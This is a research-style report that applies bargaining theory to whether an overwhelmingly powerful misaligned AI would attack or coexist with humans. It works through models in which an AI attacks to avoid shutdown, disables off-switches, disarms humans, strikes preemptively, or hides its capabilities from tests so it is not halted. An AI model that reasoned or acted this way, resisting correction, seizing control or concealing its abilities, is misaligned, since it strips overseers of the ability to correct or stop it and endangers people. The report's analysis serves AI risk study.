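# Would an overwhelmingly powerful AI attack humans or coexist with them?

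## The question, and the standard model of why wars happen

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether an AI far more powerful than humanity would attack humans or coexist with them. The AI in question is a future system, or a group of systems acting together, that would almost certainly win a conflict with humans with little loss to itself. This report refers to that degree of advantage as dominance. The question arises mainly for misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from human goals, because an AI that wanted exactly what people want would have nothing to fight them over.

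People make two opposing claims about how an overwhelmingly powerful AI would treat humans. One is that it has no need to attack, because it has little to fear from humans and even an easy fight uses up some resources. The other is that it would lose so little by attacking that a small gain, or a faint worry about what humans might do later, is reason enough. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents the second claim as the conventional wisdom, that such a system "would simply take what it wants", and then disputes it.

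Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defends that view in a post titled *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that an AI indifferent to humans would still kill them, because the biosphere holds energy it can use and because humans, having built one superintelligence, could threaten it by building another. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that Soares should put numbers on this. His own guess was that killing humans would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. With so little to gain, even a slight preference for sparing people, or for killing them, would decide the outcome. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at about a half, largely because AIs might be fighting each other or might be too weak to win without killing many people.

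People who expect peace from a dominant AI may have different reasons. Humans might still be able to deter it by threatening damage that outweighs whatever it would gain. It might be able to win but prefer a deal that gets it nearly as much without the waste of fighting. Or it might have no motive to attack, because humans hold nothing it wants or because it mildly prefers them alive. The AI's growing strength affects each reason differently. Deterrence fades almost by definition, since a side that can inflict heavy losses is not facing a dominant opponent. A deal can survive dominance, but its terms get worse for humans. Whether the AI has a motive to attack has little to do with its power. Having nothing to fear from humans removes only one motive, since the AI may still want the land, the electricity or the chips.

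*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar list (mutualism, conflict avoidance, indifference) and claims that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into one of the three. But the claim is about *mutually* powerful agents. Conflict avoidance, at least, usually depends on each side being able to hurt the other, which is no longer the case when one side is dominant.

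Formal work can hide the distinction too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses Δ for the AI's net gain from fighting. It finds that Δ must be negative for human trust and AI cooperation to form an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would abandon alone. Deterrence, a good deal or a lack of motive could each make Δ negative, but only a lack of motive would be likely to keep it negative as human power dwindled.

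### Attack, takeover and extinction

Here, an attack means using force, sabotage or seizure against humans. It need not kill anyone. An AI that disables the system meant to shut it down, or seizes a data centre, has attacked. Takeover is a much larger event. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines it as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. The definition excludes cases where AIs acquire that power through trades with humans and largely keep their side of the bargain.

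A takeover would not necessarily mean extinction either. Redwood Research guesses that, given a takeover, there is a 25% chance that everyone dies, and that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases. Expected deaths are therefore roughly half of everyone alive. The post describes itself as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the figures are best read as one informed person's hunch, and the reasoning behind them is more useful. Weaker AIs may kill more people while taking over, because they would find it harder to win without mass killing. AIs that were not trying to harm anyone could also cause extinction as a by-product of industrial expansion.

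So knowing whether the AI would attack is not enough to know whether humans would survive. Coexistence here means a lasting state in which neither side attacks, and the weaker side could still live badly under it.

### Why an AI might want what humans have

The usual argument that AI and humans would have something to fight over is instrumental convergence, which Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, takes from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Whatever an AI's final goal, it can usually pursue that goal better with more power, autonomy and resources. An AI built to prove theorems and one built to design drugs have different aims, but both would have a reason to acquire more processors and to avoid being switched off. Developers cannot simply write in a goal that avoids this problem, because an AI learns its goals through training, from a reward that only approximates what its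 developers intended.

The argument that resources are useful doesn't show that force is the best way to get them, since an AI could also buy them, bargain for them or wait. The incentive to acquire more is also much stronger for some goals than for others. An AI with an insatiable goal, meaning one that more resources always serve better, never has enough, while an AI that wants to run one laboratory well may have enough quite soon.

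### Fearon's bargaining model

Even if the AI and humans want the same things and cannot both have them, they won't necessarily fight. The standard account of why comes from the study of wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever go to war when both sides know it is costly. Both would have done better to agree to the eventual settlement without fighting. To explain a war, we therefore have to identify what stopped them from agreeing.

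Take a resource of size 1, which could be territory, energy or computing power. The AI gets a share x and humans get 1 − x. If they go to war, the winner takes everything. The AI wins with probability w, and the war costs the AI c_A and humans c_H, in the same units as the resource. War is then worth

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 − c_A = w − c_A

to the AI, and 1 − w − c_H to humans. The AI prefers peace if its share is above w − c_A. Humans prefer peace if what they keep, 1 − x, is above 1 − w − c_H, or in other words if x is below w + c_H. Both prefer peace for any x between the two limits:

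w − c_A < x < w + c_H

This interval is the bargaining range, and it is never empty when war is costly. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) gives a short proof, which divides the resource in proportion to each side's chance of winning. At x = w, the AI gets w instead of w − c_A and humans get 1 − w instead of 1 − w − c_H, so each side saves its costs of war. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* stresses that the result does not depend on the size of the costs or on who is likely to win.

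In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, less $20), so any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31 is better for both.

His costs are relative to the stakes. A state with little to gain from winning has a high cost of war in this model even if it expects hardly any damage. An AI with modest goals that humans barely obstruct therefore has a large c_A. An AI with an insatiable goal has so much to gain from the same war that its c_A is close to zero. The same expression covers all three reasons for peace. Deterrence raises c_A through the damage humans could do, and a missing motive raises it by shrinking the prize. Once c_A is larger than w, the AI would rather have nothing than fight, but a deal only requires c_A to be above zero.

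If the AI starts out with far less than w − c_A, humans have to give it some of the resource to avoid war, a policy known as accommodation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in a model of this kind, with full information, the side under threat always prefers to concede, however much it has to give up. Suppose the AI holds 0.3 of the resource, w is 0.9, and war would cost each side 0.05. Humans must then concede another 0.55, more than half of the resource. They keep 0.15, while fighting would be worth only 0.05 to them.

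This answers one common form of the argument that an AI would attack because it would lose little by doing so. The claim that "the AI would gain more from attacking than it would lose, so it will attack" is a version of what Fearon calls the positive expected utility argument, which he rejects for states. An expected gain from war is not enough to explain why states fight, because there must also be no peaceful settlement that both sides prefer.

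*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also applies bargaining theory to humans and AI. Its analysis does not require explicit negotiation, only that each side can affect the other. Humans affect the AI through the labour and chips they supply and the losses they can impose, and the AI affects humans through what it produces and what it uses up. In that paper, failure to agree need not mean war, which affects what humans can obtain from an AI that does not need them.

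The assumption that there are two sides, each acting as one, is harder to accept. Baliga and Sjöström list it among the simplifications in their survey. For humanity to act as one, somebody would need the authority to hand over half of what it owns.

### Three ways for bargains to fail

Since wars do happen, something must stop the sides from finding or keeping these deals. Fearon considers three possible explanations and thinks only two of them matter much.

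Private information is one. If both people in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. Sharing what they know could resolve the disagreement, but each has a reason to bluff and sometimes a reason to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew things about both armies that the Russians did not. They could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians would not have believed a boast and revealing the war plan would have ruined it. Goldstein expects the problem to be worse between humans and AI, because AI capabilities are so hard to measure and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from.

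The second candidate is a commitment problem, where a deal both sides would like fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust the other's promise of peace. The same problem arises when one side expects to grow stronger and can't credibly promise not to use its new strength.

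Another possible cause of war is a stake that can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian war, for example, grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since states can compensate each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two sides could always replace a war with a lottery at the same odds and avoid the losses from fighting, but the loser of the draw may fight anyway. This argument helps with the difficult case of an AI that counts total control as success and anything less as worthless. Such an AI would see no value in a share of 0.97, but it would still do better with a peaceful lottery than a destructive war, if anyone could enforce the result.

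An off-switch looks like another indivisible stake, because it either works or it doesn't. Goldstein also treats it as a commitment problem, because an AI that agrees to a working off-switch weakens its position in every later bargain.

Powell also warns against relying too heavily on private information to explain war. If ignorance were the cause, learning about an opponent should make war less likely. But as Britain learned more about Hitler in 1939, it became surer that it could not satisfy him. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to Neville Chamberlain that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him. Measuring an AI's aims better could likewise make humans surer that they cannot satisfy it.

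### What dominance does to the terms

The basic result doesn't require the two sides to be anywhere near equal in power. Inequality changes the terms of a peaceful settlement. The AI will accept no less than w − c_A, so humans can get at most 1 − w + c_A.

| AI's chance of winning (w) | Cost of war to the AI (c_A) | Least the AI accepts | Most humans can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
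| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The share humans can hope for is their chance of winning, 1 − w, plus the losses they would inflict on the AI in defeat, c_A. Near the bottom of the table, the second part is larger. At w = 0.99, two thirds of the share comes from the AI's wish to avoid those losses. Larger losses for humans, c_H, don't increase the share and only make humans willing to accept less.

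These figures are also upper limits. In Fearon's simplest version, one state changes the situation and the other must accept the change or fight. The first state does best by leaving the other indifferent between the two. A dominant AI seems more likely than humans to be the one that moves first. If w is 0.6 and war would cost humans 0.3, an AI that moves first can leave them with 0.1 instead of 0.5. If w is 0.99, it can leave them with nothing, because any war cost above 0.01 makes fighting worse for humans than total surrender.

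The model therefore predicts peace at almost any ratio of power, but the weaker side's share shrinks as its strength and the stronger side's costs of fighting fall. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, under the heading "Negotiation relies on a balance of power", that strong imbalances between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker one. Fearon's model supports that heading only in part, because an agreement can exist without a balance of power but may not be worth having for the weaker side. A share of 0.03 would be immense wealth if the resource were the reachable universe, but it would mean famine if the resource were the world's farmland.

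Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI of roughly human-level power because the costs of conflict disappear as the gap in power approaches its limit, and strategic models then no longer apply, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. At the bottom of the table, where w = 1 and c_A = 0, the AI is exactly indifferent between receiving everything and taking it. The model doesn't predict war in this case, but nothing in it holds the AI back, so some consideration outside the model, such as Christiano's slight preference, would have to decide the outcome.

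Short of that limit, peace becomes more fragile as well as worse for humans. The AI cannot hold more than the whole resource, so once w + c_H passes 1, the width of the bargaining range equals the largest share humans can get, which is 0.03 in the third row. Fearon suggests that private information may do more damage when the range is narrow. He also shows that a state unsure how much its opponent will tolerate typically runs some risk of war, provided its own costs are not too large. A dominant AI's costs are small, so it has little reason to demand less to reduce that risk.

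The basic model also leaves out the resources needed to keep the peace. Powell points out that states may prefer to fight when deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Soares makes this kind of argument in his remark about clever antagonists, since he thinks killing humans would be much easier than watching them indefinitely for attempts to build a rival AI. Let g be the share of the resource that the AI would use to guard against humans in peacetime, and suppose that a war would end the need for guarding. The AI then needs at least w − c_A + g, and the most humans can get drops to 1 − w + c_A − g. Peace becomes impossible in the first row of the table only if guarding uses almost half the resource, but in the third row anything above 0.03 is too much. Another commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that g would be tiny, because even several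 superintelligent police for every human would use far less than a trillionth of the resources such an AI commands. When w is 1, a deal exists only if g is smaller than c_A, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

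## Fear: when the risk of being shut down makes attack worthwhile

An AI that would almost certainly win a war with humans could still lose everything if they switched it off first. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov works out when that risk would make an attack worthwhile. In his basic model, the AI's only motive for attacking is fear that humans might shut it down.

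The AI earns 1 in each period that it runs. In every period there is a chance h that humans shut it down for good. The AI can accept this risk indefinitely or attack. An attack always succeeds and removes the risk forever, but the AI loses C once, measured in periods of earnings, and earns nothing in the period when it attacks. The discount factor d sets how much the AI cares about later periods. At d = 0.99, earnings one period away count for 99% as much as earnings now, and an endless stream of 1 per period is worth 1/(1 − d) = 100.

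Under human control, that stream may stop. The AI is still running after t periods with chance (1 − h)^t, so its expected earnings are

1 + d(1 − h) + d²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − d(1 − h))

An AI that attacks at once pays C and then collects d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d). The gain from attack is the difference between the two options:

−C + d/(1 − d) − 1/(1 − d(1 − h))

With a discount factor of d = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of h = 0.01 per period, staying under human control is worth 50.25 to the AI. The 1% risk removes about half the value of its future. Attacking is worth 99 − C, so the AI does better by attacking if C is below 48.75. With d = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the cutoff is only 3.74. The second AI faces ten times the risk, but it would accept a much smaller loss to end that risk because it cares much less about future periods.

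Whether an AI would attack depends heavily on its patience, d. When C is zero, Saklakov shows that attack pays if d is above (1 − √h)/(1 − h), which is about 0.91 for h = 0.01. An AI with d = 0.5 would not attack even if humans had a 50% chance of shutting it down in each period. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* likewise expects that many takeover plans would require an AI to be fairly patient, depending on how fast it could seize power and use it. Nobody has measured d for a real system, and Saklakov doesn't specify how long a period is. An AI with d = 0.99 looks ahead a few months if a period is a day, and about a century if a period is a year.

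He also makes the broader claim that almost any misaligned AI would eventually gain by attacking, which his formula doesn't support. He bases this on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that most goals give an AI reason to avoid being shut down. But an AI can lose more by attacking than it gains by avoiding shutdown. In one of his own examples, an AI with d = 0.99 and h = 0.01 does better to tolerate the risk, because it would lose 50 by attacking.

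### What dominance does to fear

Since d/(1 − d) is the same as 1/(1 − d) − 1, the condition for attack can take a simpler form:

1/(1 − d) − 1/(1 − d(1 − h)) > C + 1

The left side is what the AI expects to lose through shutdown, and the right side is the total loss from attacking, including the period of lost earnings. The calculations from here on use new values in Saklakov's formula or extend it, and do not appear in his paper.

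If h is 0, the AI expects to lose nothing, and its gain from attack is −C − 1. A perfectly safe AI has no motive of fear, however cheap victory would be. This supports the view that an overwhelmingly powerful AI would leave humans alone, but the result is fragile, because a very small risk can be enough to reverse it. For an AI with d = 0.99:

| Cost of attack (C) | Risk per period above which attack pays (h) | Chance of shutdown within 100 periods at that risk |
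|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.00125 | 12% |
| 48.75 | 0.01 | 63% |
| 90 | 0.1 | almost certain |
| 98 or more | attack never pays | |

Growing power lowers both h and C, so the outcome depends on which falls faster. At low levels of risk, each 0.0001 of h reduces this AI's earnings by about one period's worth. Suppose it starts with h = 0.01 and C = 60. Attacking would leave it worse off by about 11. If it grows strong enough to cut both numbers to a tenth, attacking would leave it better off by 2. Another tenfold cut brings h to 0.0001 and C to 0.6, and attacking would then leave it slightly worse off. In this example, the AI has the most reason to attack when it is partway to dominance.

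At the end of that example, the AI stays peaceful only because attacking would mean losing a period of earnings. Its expected loss from the risk of shutdown at that stage is 0.98, which is more than the 0.6 it would otherwise lose by attacking, so an AI that could attack without interrupting its other work would still do so. If it lost nothing by attacking, any risk of shutdown above zero would be enough reason to attack.

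C can include more than damage and spent resources. Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one with an enormous C, because harming humans is itself a loss to the AI. Dominance reduces the damage that humans can do, but it has no obvious effect on the AI's aversion to harming them. Once h falls to 0.0001, an aversion worth one period's earnings would be enough to prevent an attack by an AI with d = 0.99. The slight preferences that Christiano considers decisive would therefore matter most when humans are weakest.

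### Can trust last?

Saklakov then models the decision as a two-player game. Humans choose whether to trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Both do well if humans trust the AI and it cooperates. If humans trust the AI and it fights, it takes over and they do very badly. If humans shut down an AI that would have cooperated, it gets nothing and they lose its services. If both sides attack, both do badly.

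When the gain from attack is negative, an AI that humans trust does best by cooperating, and humans do best by trusting it, so peace is an equilibrium. Saklakov claims that no stable peace exists when the gain is zero or more. The AI would exploit trust, so humans would try to shut it down first, and the AI would fight because it expected that attempt.

This isn't quite right when the gain is exactly zero. The AI is then indifferent and would do no better by fighting, so trust and cooperation are still an equilibrium in the usual sense.

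The bigger problem is that Saklakov holds h fixed. His calculation of the gain from attack assumes that humans keep shutting the AI down at some rate, but trusting the AI in his game means letting it run without intervening. If humans did that, h would be 0 and the gain would be −C − 1, which is always negative, so peace would always be an equilibrium. Mutual attack would also be one if an AI under attack did better by fighting back than by submitting. Saklakov acknowledges that an AI expecting an imminent human attack would gain more from fighting, and by the same reasoning it would gain less if it expected humans to leave it alone.

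His conclusion therefore depends on some risk of shutdown remaining even when humans trust the AI. This is plausible, since a new government might reverse the policy or a company might replace the system with a newer one. Humans would have to make a promise that the AI could rely on for as long as it cared about the future. This is a commitment problem in which the doubt is about the weaker side's promise. At d = 0.99 and C = 0, the chance of humans breaking the promise would have to stay below about 1 in 10,000 per period, and at C = 10, below about 1 in 800.

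Both players also need to know whether the gain is positive. With d = 0.99 and h = 0.01, it is hard to see how an outsider could tell an AI that would lose 48 by attacking, which is dangerous, from one that would lose 50, which isn't. Saklakov accepts that humans might attack an AI that had no wish to fight because they doubted this. He also cites proofs that planning problems of this general type can be intractable, but those proofs concern the worst case, so they don't rule out checking a particular AI.

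### How much the other assumptions matter

In the model, the AI is certain to win if it attacks, yet humans can shut it down in any period before that. These can both be true if whoever moves first wins, since an off-switch works only until the AI disables it. But an AI that humans can still shut down is not yet fully dominant. Humans would have no reason to try to shut down a fully dominant AI, because the attempt would fail. The cycle of mutual suspicion in Saklakov's game therefore describes the period before dominance better than the period after it.

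Certain victory is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the AI wins with probability w and otherwise loses all its future earnings. With d = 0.99, h = 0.01 and C = 0, it would attack only if w were above 0.51. The threshold rises to 0.92 at h = 0.001 and 0.99 at h = 0.0002, so an AI that is nearly safe has to be nearly certain of winning before fear alone gives it a reason to fight. An AI in greater danger would attack at much lower odds, and at h = 0.1 a probability of about 0.09 would be enough.

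Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, greatly underestimate how easily humans could keep control. If that is right, w is lower than they think, which should discourage an attack. But humans who keep control can also switch the AI off, which raises h and makes an attack more attractive even when it is unlikely to succeed.

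The AI in Saklakov's model cannot bargain either, so Fearon's objection applies. Even when the AI does better by attacking than by submitting, both sides may do better still with a deal. If d = 0.99, h = 0.01 and C = 10, attacking is worth 89 to the AI and submitting is worth 50.25. Humans could make submitting worth as much as attacking by raising what the AI gets under their control by 77%, or by cutting the risk of shutdown from 0.01 to 0.00125. They might lose little from the second option if they rarely wanted to shut the AI down anyway, but they would give up most of their ability to correct a mistake.

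If h and C are fixed, the AI should either attack at once or never. In a footnote, Saklakov notes that this would change if waiting lowered C or made an attack more likely to succeed. For example, if h is 0.01 and C is 10 now but will later fall to 0, an AI with d = 0.99 would wait up to 11 periods. An AI that is growing stronger may therefore leave humans alone only because it expects a better opportunity to attack later, which gives humans a reason to attack first.

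Finally, the AI earns the same amount after winning as before. If victory raised its earnings by just 2%, an AI with d = 0.99 and no risk of being shut down would attack whenever C was below about 1. The zero-risk result removes fear as a motive, but the AI could still attack to gain resources.

### The threat of a second AI

A truly dominant AI would presumably have disabled any off-switch, so it is unlikely to fear one. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, argues in *The Problem*, its 2025 introduction to the case for extinction risk, that a more lasting threat would remain. Even if humans could not harm a superintelligence themselves, they could build a second one with different goals. MIRI expects that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals for good would probably take it. Soares, who also relies on this argument, grants in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans alone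 might stand no chance against the first superintelligence.

In Saklakov's model, h then becomes the chance per period that humans build a rival that defeats the first AI. So h could stay above zero even after the AI had become far too strong for humans to fight, because the danger to it would depend on what humans could still build rather than on their current strength.

But for this threat to arise, people would need to assemble enough chips and electricity without the first AI noticing or stopping them. The new system would then have to catch up despite the first AI's head start, and choose to fight rather than agree to divide the available resources. If the chance of all this happening were 1 in 10,000 per period, an AI with d = 0.99 would be close to indifferent about attacking at C = 0. At one in a million, the threat would reduce its expected total earnings by only a hundredth of what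 it earns in one period. Neither MIRI nor Soares estimates this chance, so their argument establishes a possible motive but doesn't show that it is strong enough to matter.

The argument also works best if there is only one powerful AI, which one commenter on Soares's post thought unlikely. If several already exist, killing humans would prevent new rivals from appearing but leave the existing ones in place. Humans would still be at risk. Saklakov suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might attack humans first to gain an advantage over the other. Another commenter expected competing AIs to cooperate in disempowering humans, much as colonial powers fought each other while conquering other peoples. In Saklakov's scenario, the AI attacks humans mainly because it fears the other AI.

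### Disarming people instead of killing them

Humans threaten the AI through particular things they control, such as off-switches, data centres and chip factories, so an attack motivated by fear could stop at taking those away. Since the effort and risk of an attack would fall on the AI, it would choose the method that removed the threat with the least of both.

MIRI's proposals for stopping people from building a superintelligence don't require killing them. MIRI wants governments to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and tightly control what that work requires. These rules are meant to protect humans from AI, but an AI capable of defeating every government could presumably enforce similar ones to protect itself.

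Soares may be right that killing people would be easier than monitoring them, but Christiano's estimates suggest that it would save an AI very little. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on guarding against humans and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. If serious trouble meant losing everything, the guarding and the remaining risk would together reduce the expected value of an AI's future by about a ten-millionth of one period's earnings, assuming d = 0.99 and a whole future worth 100 periods' earnings. Killing everyone would save it at most that much. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for the saving to be large.

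They also assume a very powerful AI. Christiano thinks that a weaker one might find it hard to be sure humans were no threat without killing them. Redwood Research similarly says that an AI that has seized much, but not all, power could improve its odds of keeping it by killing most people. But sparing people might help it keep human allies for a while. Leaving aside worlds where industrial expansion kills everyone, Redwood Research guesses that the struggle for power would kill about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction.

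Fear is therefore most likely to lead to mass killing when an AI is strong enough to attack but too weak to guard against the survivors. A stronger AI could stop at disarmament, leaving people alive but unable to build advanced AI and with little ability to resist whatever it did next. In a comment under his post, Soares mentions a future in which humanity is "shackled forever to a low tech level", but considers it unlikely. An AI motivated only by fear would have no reason to go beyond disarmament, but also no reason to ever loosen the restrictions.

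## Rising power and hidden strength: reasons to strike before dominance is complete

Humans will build any AI and run it on hardware they own, so at first they will be able to switch it off. An AI that becomes too powerful for them to stop must therefore first pass through a period in which humans could still win. Peace may break down in that period even if both sides would have kept it later. Humans may attack because they know they will gain little from peace once the AI is dominant. The AI may attack because it expects this, or it may pretend to be weak until nobody can stop it.

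### A promise the AI would not keep

Fearon and Powell treat shifting power as a commitment problem. A side that is growing stronger can offer good terms today, but it will want better ones once it is strong, and nobody can hold it to the old ones. The other side may then prefer a preventive attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

The numbers in the following example are illustrative and come from neither paper. The resource is worth 1 in each of two periods, and both periods count equally. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 now and will be 0.98 later. A war now settles who holds the resource in both periods and costs humans 0.2 once, so fighting now is worth

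2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2

to humans. If they keep the peace, the most they can get in the first period is the whole resource. In the second period, a war would cost the AI only 0.02, so it will accept no less than 0.96 and humans can get at most 0.04. Peace is worth at most 1.04 to them, so they fight.

Both sides lose by this. Suppose a war now would also reduce the AI's payoff by 0.2, so that it expects 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 from fighting. If the AI took nothing now and 0.7 later, humans would get 1.3, and both sides would be better off than in a war. But humans know in advance that the AI could get 0.96 instead of 0.7 in the second period. They can't make up for the difference by taking more now, because they are already taking everything.

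The result in this example depends on a few of the numbers. Humans would keep the peace if the AI's later chance of winning were below 0.82, or if the damage to them from a war now were above 0.36. They would also keep it if they gave the second period less than about three quarters of the weight of the first, so far-sighted humans are the most likely to attack. Once the AI's present chance of winning passes 0.38, attacking is worth less to humans than peace, which gives them one good period and then only 0.04 in the second. At that point the AI would still probably lose a war.

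### Slow and fast rises

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war. Bargaining fails when the shift in power within a single period is larger than the amount the two sides would save by not fighting. In his version of Fearon's model, the two sides divide a resource in every period forever, and a war destroys a fraction k of all of it. If the rising side's chance of winning jumps by Δ and then stays constant, and both sides are patient enough, the declining side fights when

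Δ(1 − k) > k

If war destroys a fifth of everything, a jump of more than 0.25 is enough to end peace. Peace would survive a jump from 0.3 to 0.98 only if war destroyed at least about 40% of everything.

A slower rise is less dangerous, because humans enjoy good terms for longer and the AI has to wait for better ones. In an extension of Powell's model where k is 0.2 and the discount factor d is 0.99, a steady rise from 0.3 to 0.98 leaves room for a deal throughout only if it takes at least 58 periods. If d is 0.9, six periods are enough. The rise has to be slower when war is less destructive, taking about 91 periods if war destroys only a tenth of the resource and d is 0.99.

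The deal itself can also shift power. An AI that bargains for more chips becomes stronger by getting them, and can then demand more. Powell describes a surprising result from a 1996 paper by Fearon. If each small concession causes only a small change in power, the two sides never fight. The rising side keeps asking for slightly more, each time leaving the other side indifferent between accepting and going to war. Suppose the AI's chance of winning equals the share it holds, the discount factor d is 0.9, and a war would do humans as much harm as losing the whole resource for two periods. The AI then takes another 0.02 of the resource each period. Starting from 0.3, it has everything after 35 periods, and at no point would humans have gained by fighting.

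This peace depends on power shifting without sudden jumps. Powell shows that if a concession would abruptly improve one side's chances of winning, as control of a mountain pass might, sufficiently patient sides will fight over it. Control of an off-switch or of advanced chip factories could be such a concession.

Goldstein uses Fearon's 1996 result to argue that sudden gains in AI ability may be among the most dangerous. But that result is about power that one side concedes to the other, and an AI may gain abilities whether or not anyone concedes anything. When power shifts without concessions, even a smooth rise can cause a war if it is fast enough.

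Goldstein expects AI power to rise quickly because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities abruptly as they grow, and may eventually speed up their own development. Much of his evidence is about performance on standard tests, but he writes that there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of victory. A jump in scores might therefore leave that chance almost unchanged, while a small improvement in one skill, such as breaking into computer systems, might raise it a lot.

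### When the AI strikes first

According to Goldstein, a rising power may strike first if it sees that its opponent is about to attack. This seems odd, since the rising power only has to wait to become stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will avoid war so that their power can keep growing. In the two-period example, the AI would get at least 0.96 from peace and only 0.4 from a war now.

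But it gets the 0.96 only if humans let it grow. Suppose striking first would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5. An attack would then be worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the AI, which is less than peace but twice the 0.4 it would get by waiting for humans to attack. The attack would be pre-emptive, because the AI would not make it if it trusted humans to leave it alone. If striking first did not improve its odds, the AI would have no reason to start the war.

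Fearon shows that a first-strike advantage rules out peace altogether when the AI's chance of winning if it strikes first exceeds its chance if humans strike first by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. If each side's losses are 0.2, the difference must be more than 0.4. An off-switch could easily make that much difference if the AI can disable it before anyone uses it but not afterwards. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Repeated interaction doesn't help, because the loser of the first exchange may never be able to retaliate.

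Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of moving first, but he finds no sign that they thought attacking was best regardless of how the diplomatic issues were resolved. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war and make other problems harder to solve. Still, a rising power does not always wait to grow stronger before it fights. Monteiro and Debs point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

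### Halting the AI instead of fighting it

Humans might not need a war to stop an AI from growing more powerful. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni presents a two-period model. Humans and an AI agree on a division in the first period. Humans can then halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep the existing terms, or let it continue and accept whatever terms they can get from the stronger AI.

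They halt whenever the later terms would be worse for them. If they would halt at one level of later independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level at which a deal is still possible. In this model, they lose only what the stronger AI would have provided if they halt, so a much smaller expected loss is enough to make them halt than to make them go to war.

Halting can still be wasteful, because the stronger AI might produce so much more that some division would leave both sides better off than a halt. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit in advance to a later division, humans would halt only when no division would leave both better off. If the AI can't make a credible promise, humans may have to give up those gains.

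Making the AI care more about humans does not necessarily reduce this waste. In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's output per unit of resource rises from 2 to 100, and he varies how independent the later AI is and how hard it can bargain. When the AI gives human welfare no weight, humans wastefully halt it in 65% of the combinations. At a weight of 0.8 out of 1, the figure rises to 86%, because the AI gives humans all the resources in the first period, which leaves them more to lose. It falls to 43% at a weight of 0.99 and reaches zero by 0.998. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and do not estimate how often humans would really do this.

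Mohseni's AI can't resist a halt. An AI that could resist would weigh accepting the halt against attacking, much as the AI in Saklakov's model weighs attacking against the risk of shutdown. It would lose less from Mohseni's kind of halt than from a shutdown, though, because it would keep running and retain its existing share.

### Why a capable AI would hide its strength

Besides fighting back, the AI can avoid being stopped by hiding that its power will grow. In the two-period example, suppose humans wrongly believe that the AI's chance of winning will stay at 0.3 and that a war will still cost it 0.2. They think the AI would expect 0.4 from a war now and 0.1 from a war later, so they expect to keep the peace by giving it 0.3 now and 0.1 later. That would leave them with 1.6, compared with 1.2 from attacking, so they don't attack. But once the AI has grown, it takes 0.96 instead of 0.1,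 and humans get only 0.74 in total.

Mohseni shows that even well-intentioned AIs might hide how capable they are. In his second model, humans test an AI and then decide whether to let it run. They would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, because they can't tell whether it is aligned. A highly capable AI can hide its ability at some loss to itself, but the test may still reveal it. If that loss is small enough and highly capable AIs are not too common, the model has only one kind of outcome, leaving aside strategies that involve choosing at random. In that outcome, every highly capable AI hides its ability, whatever its goals, so hiding is not evidence of bad intentions.

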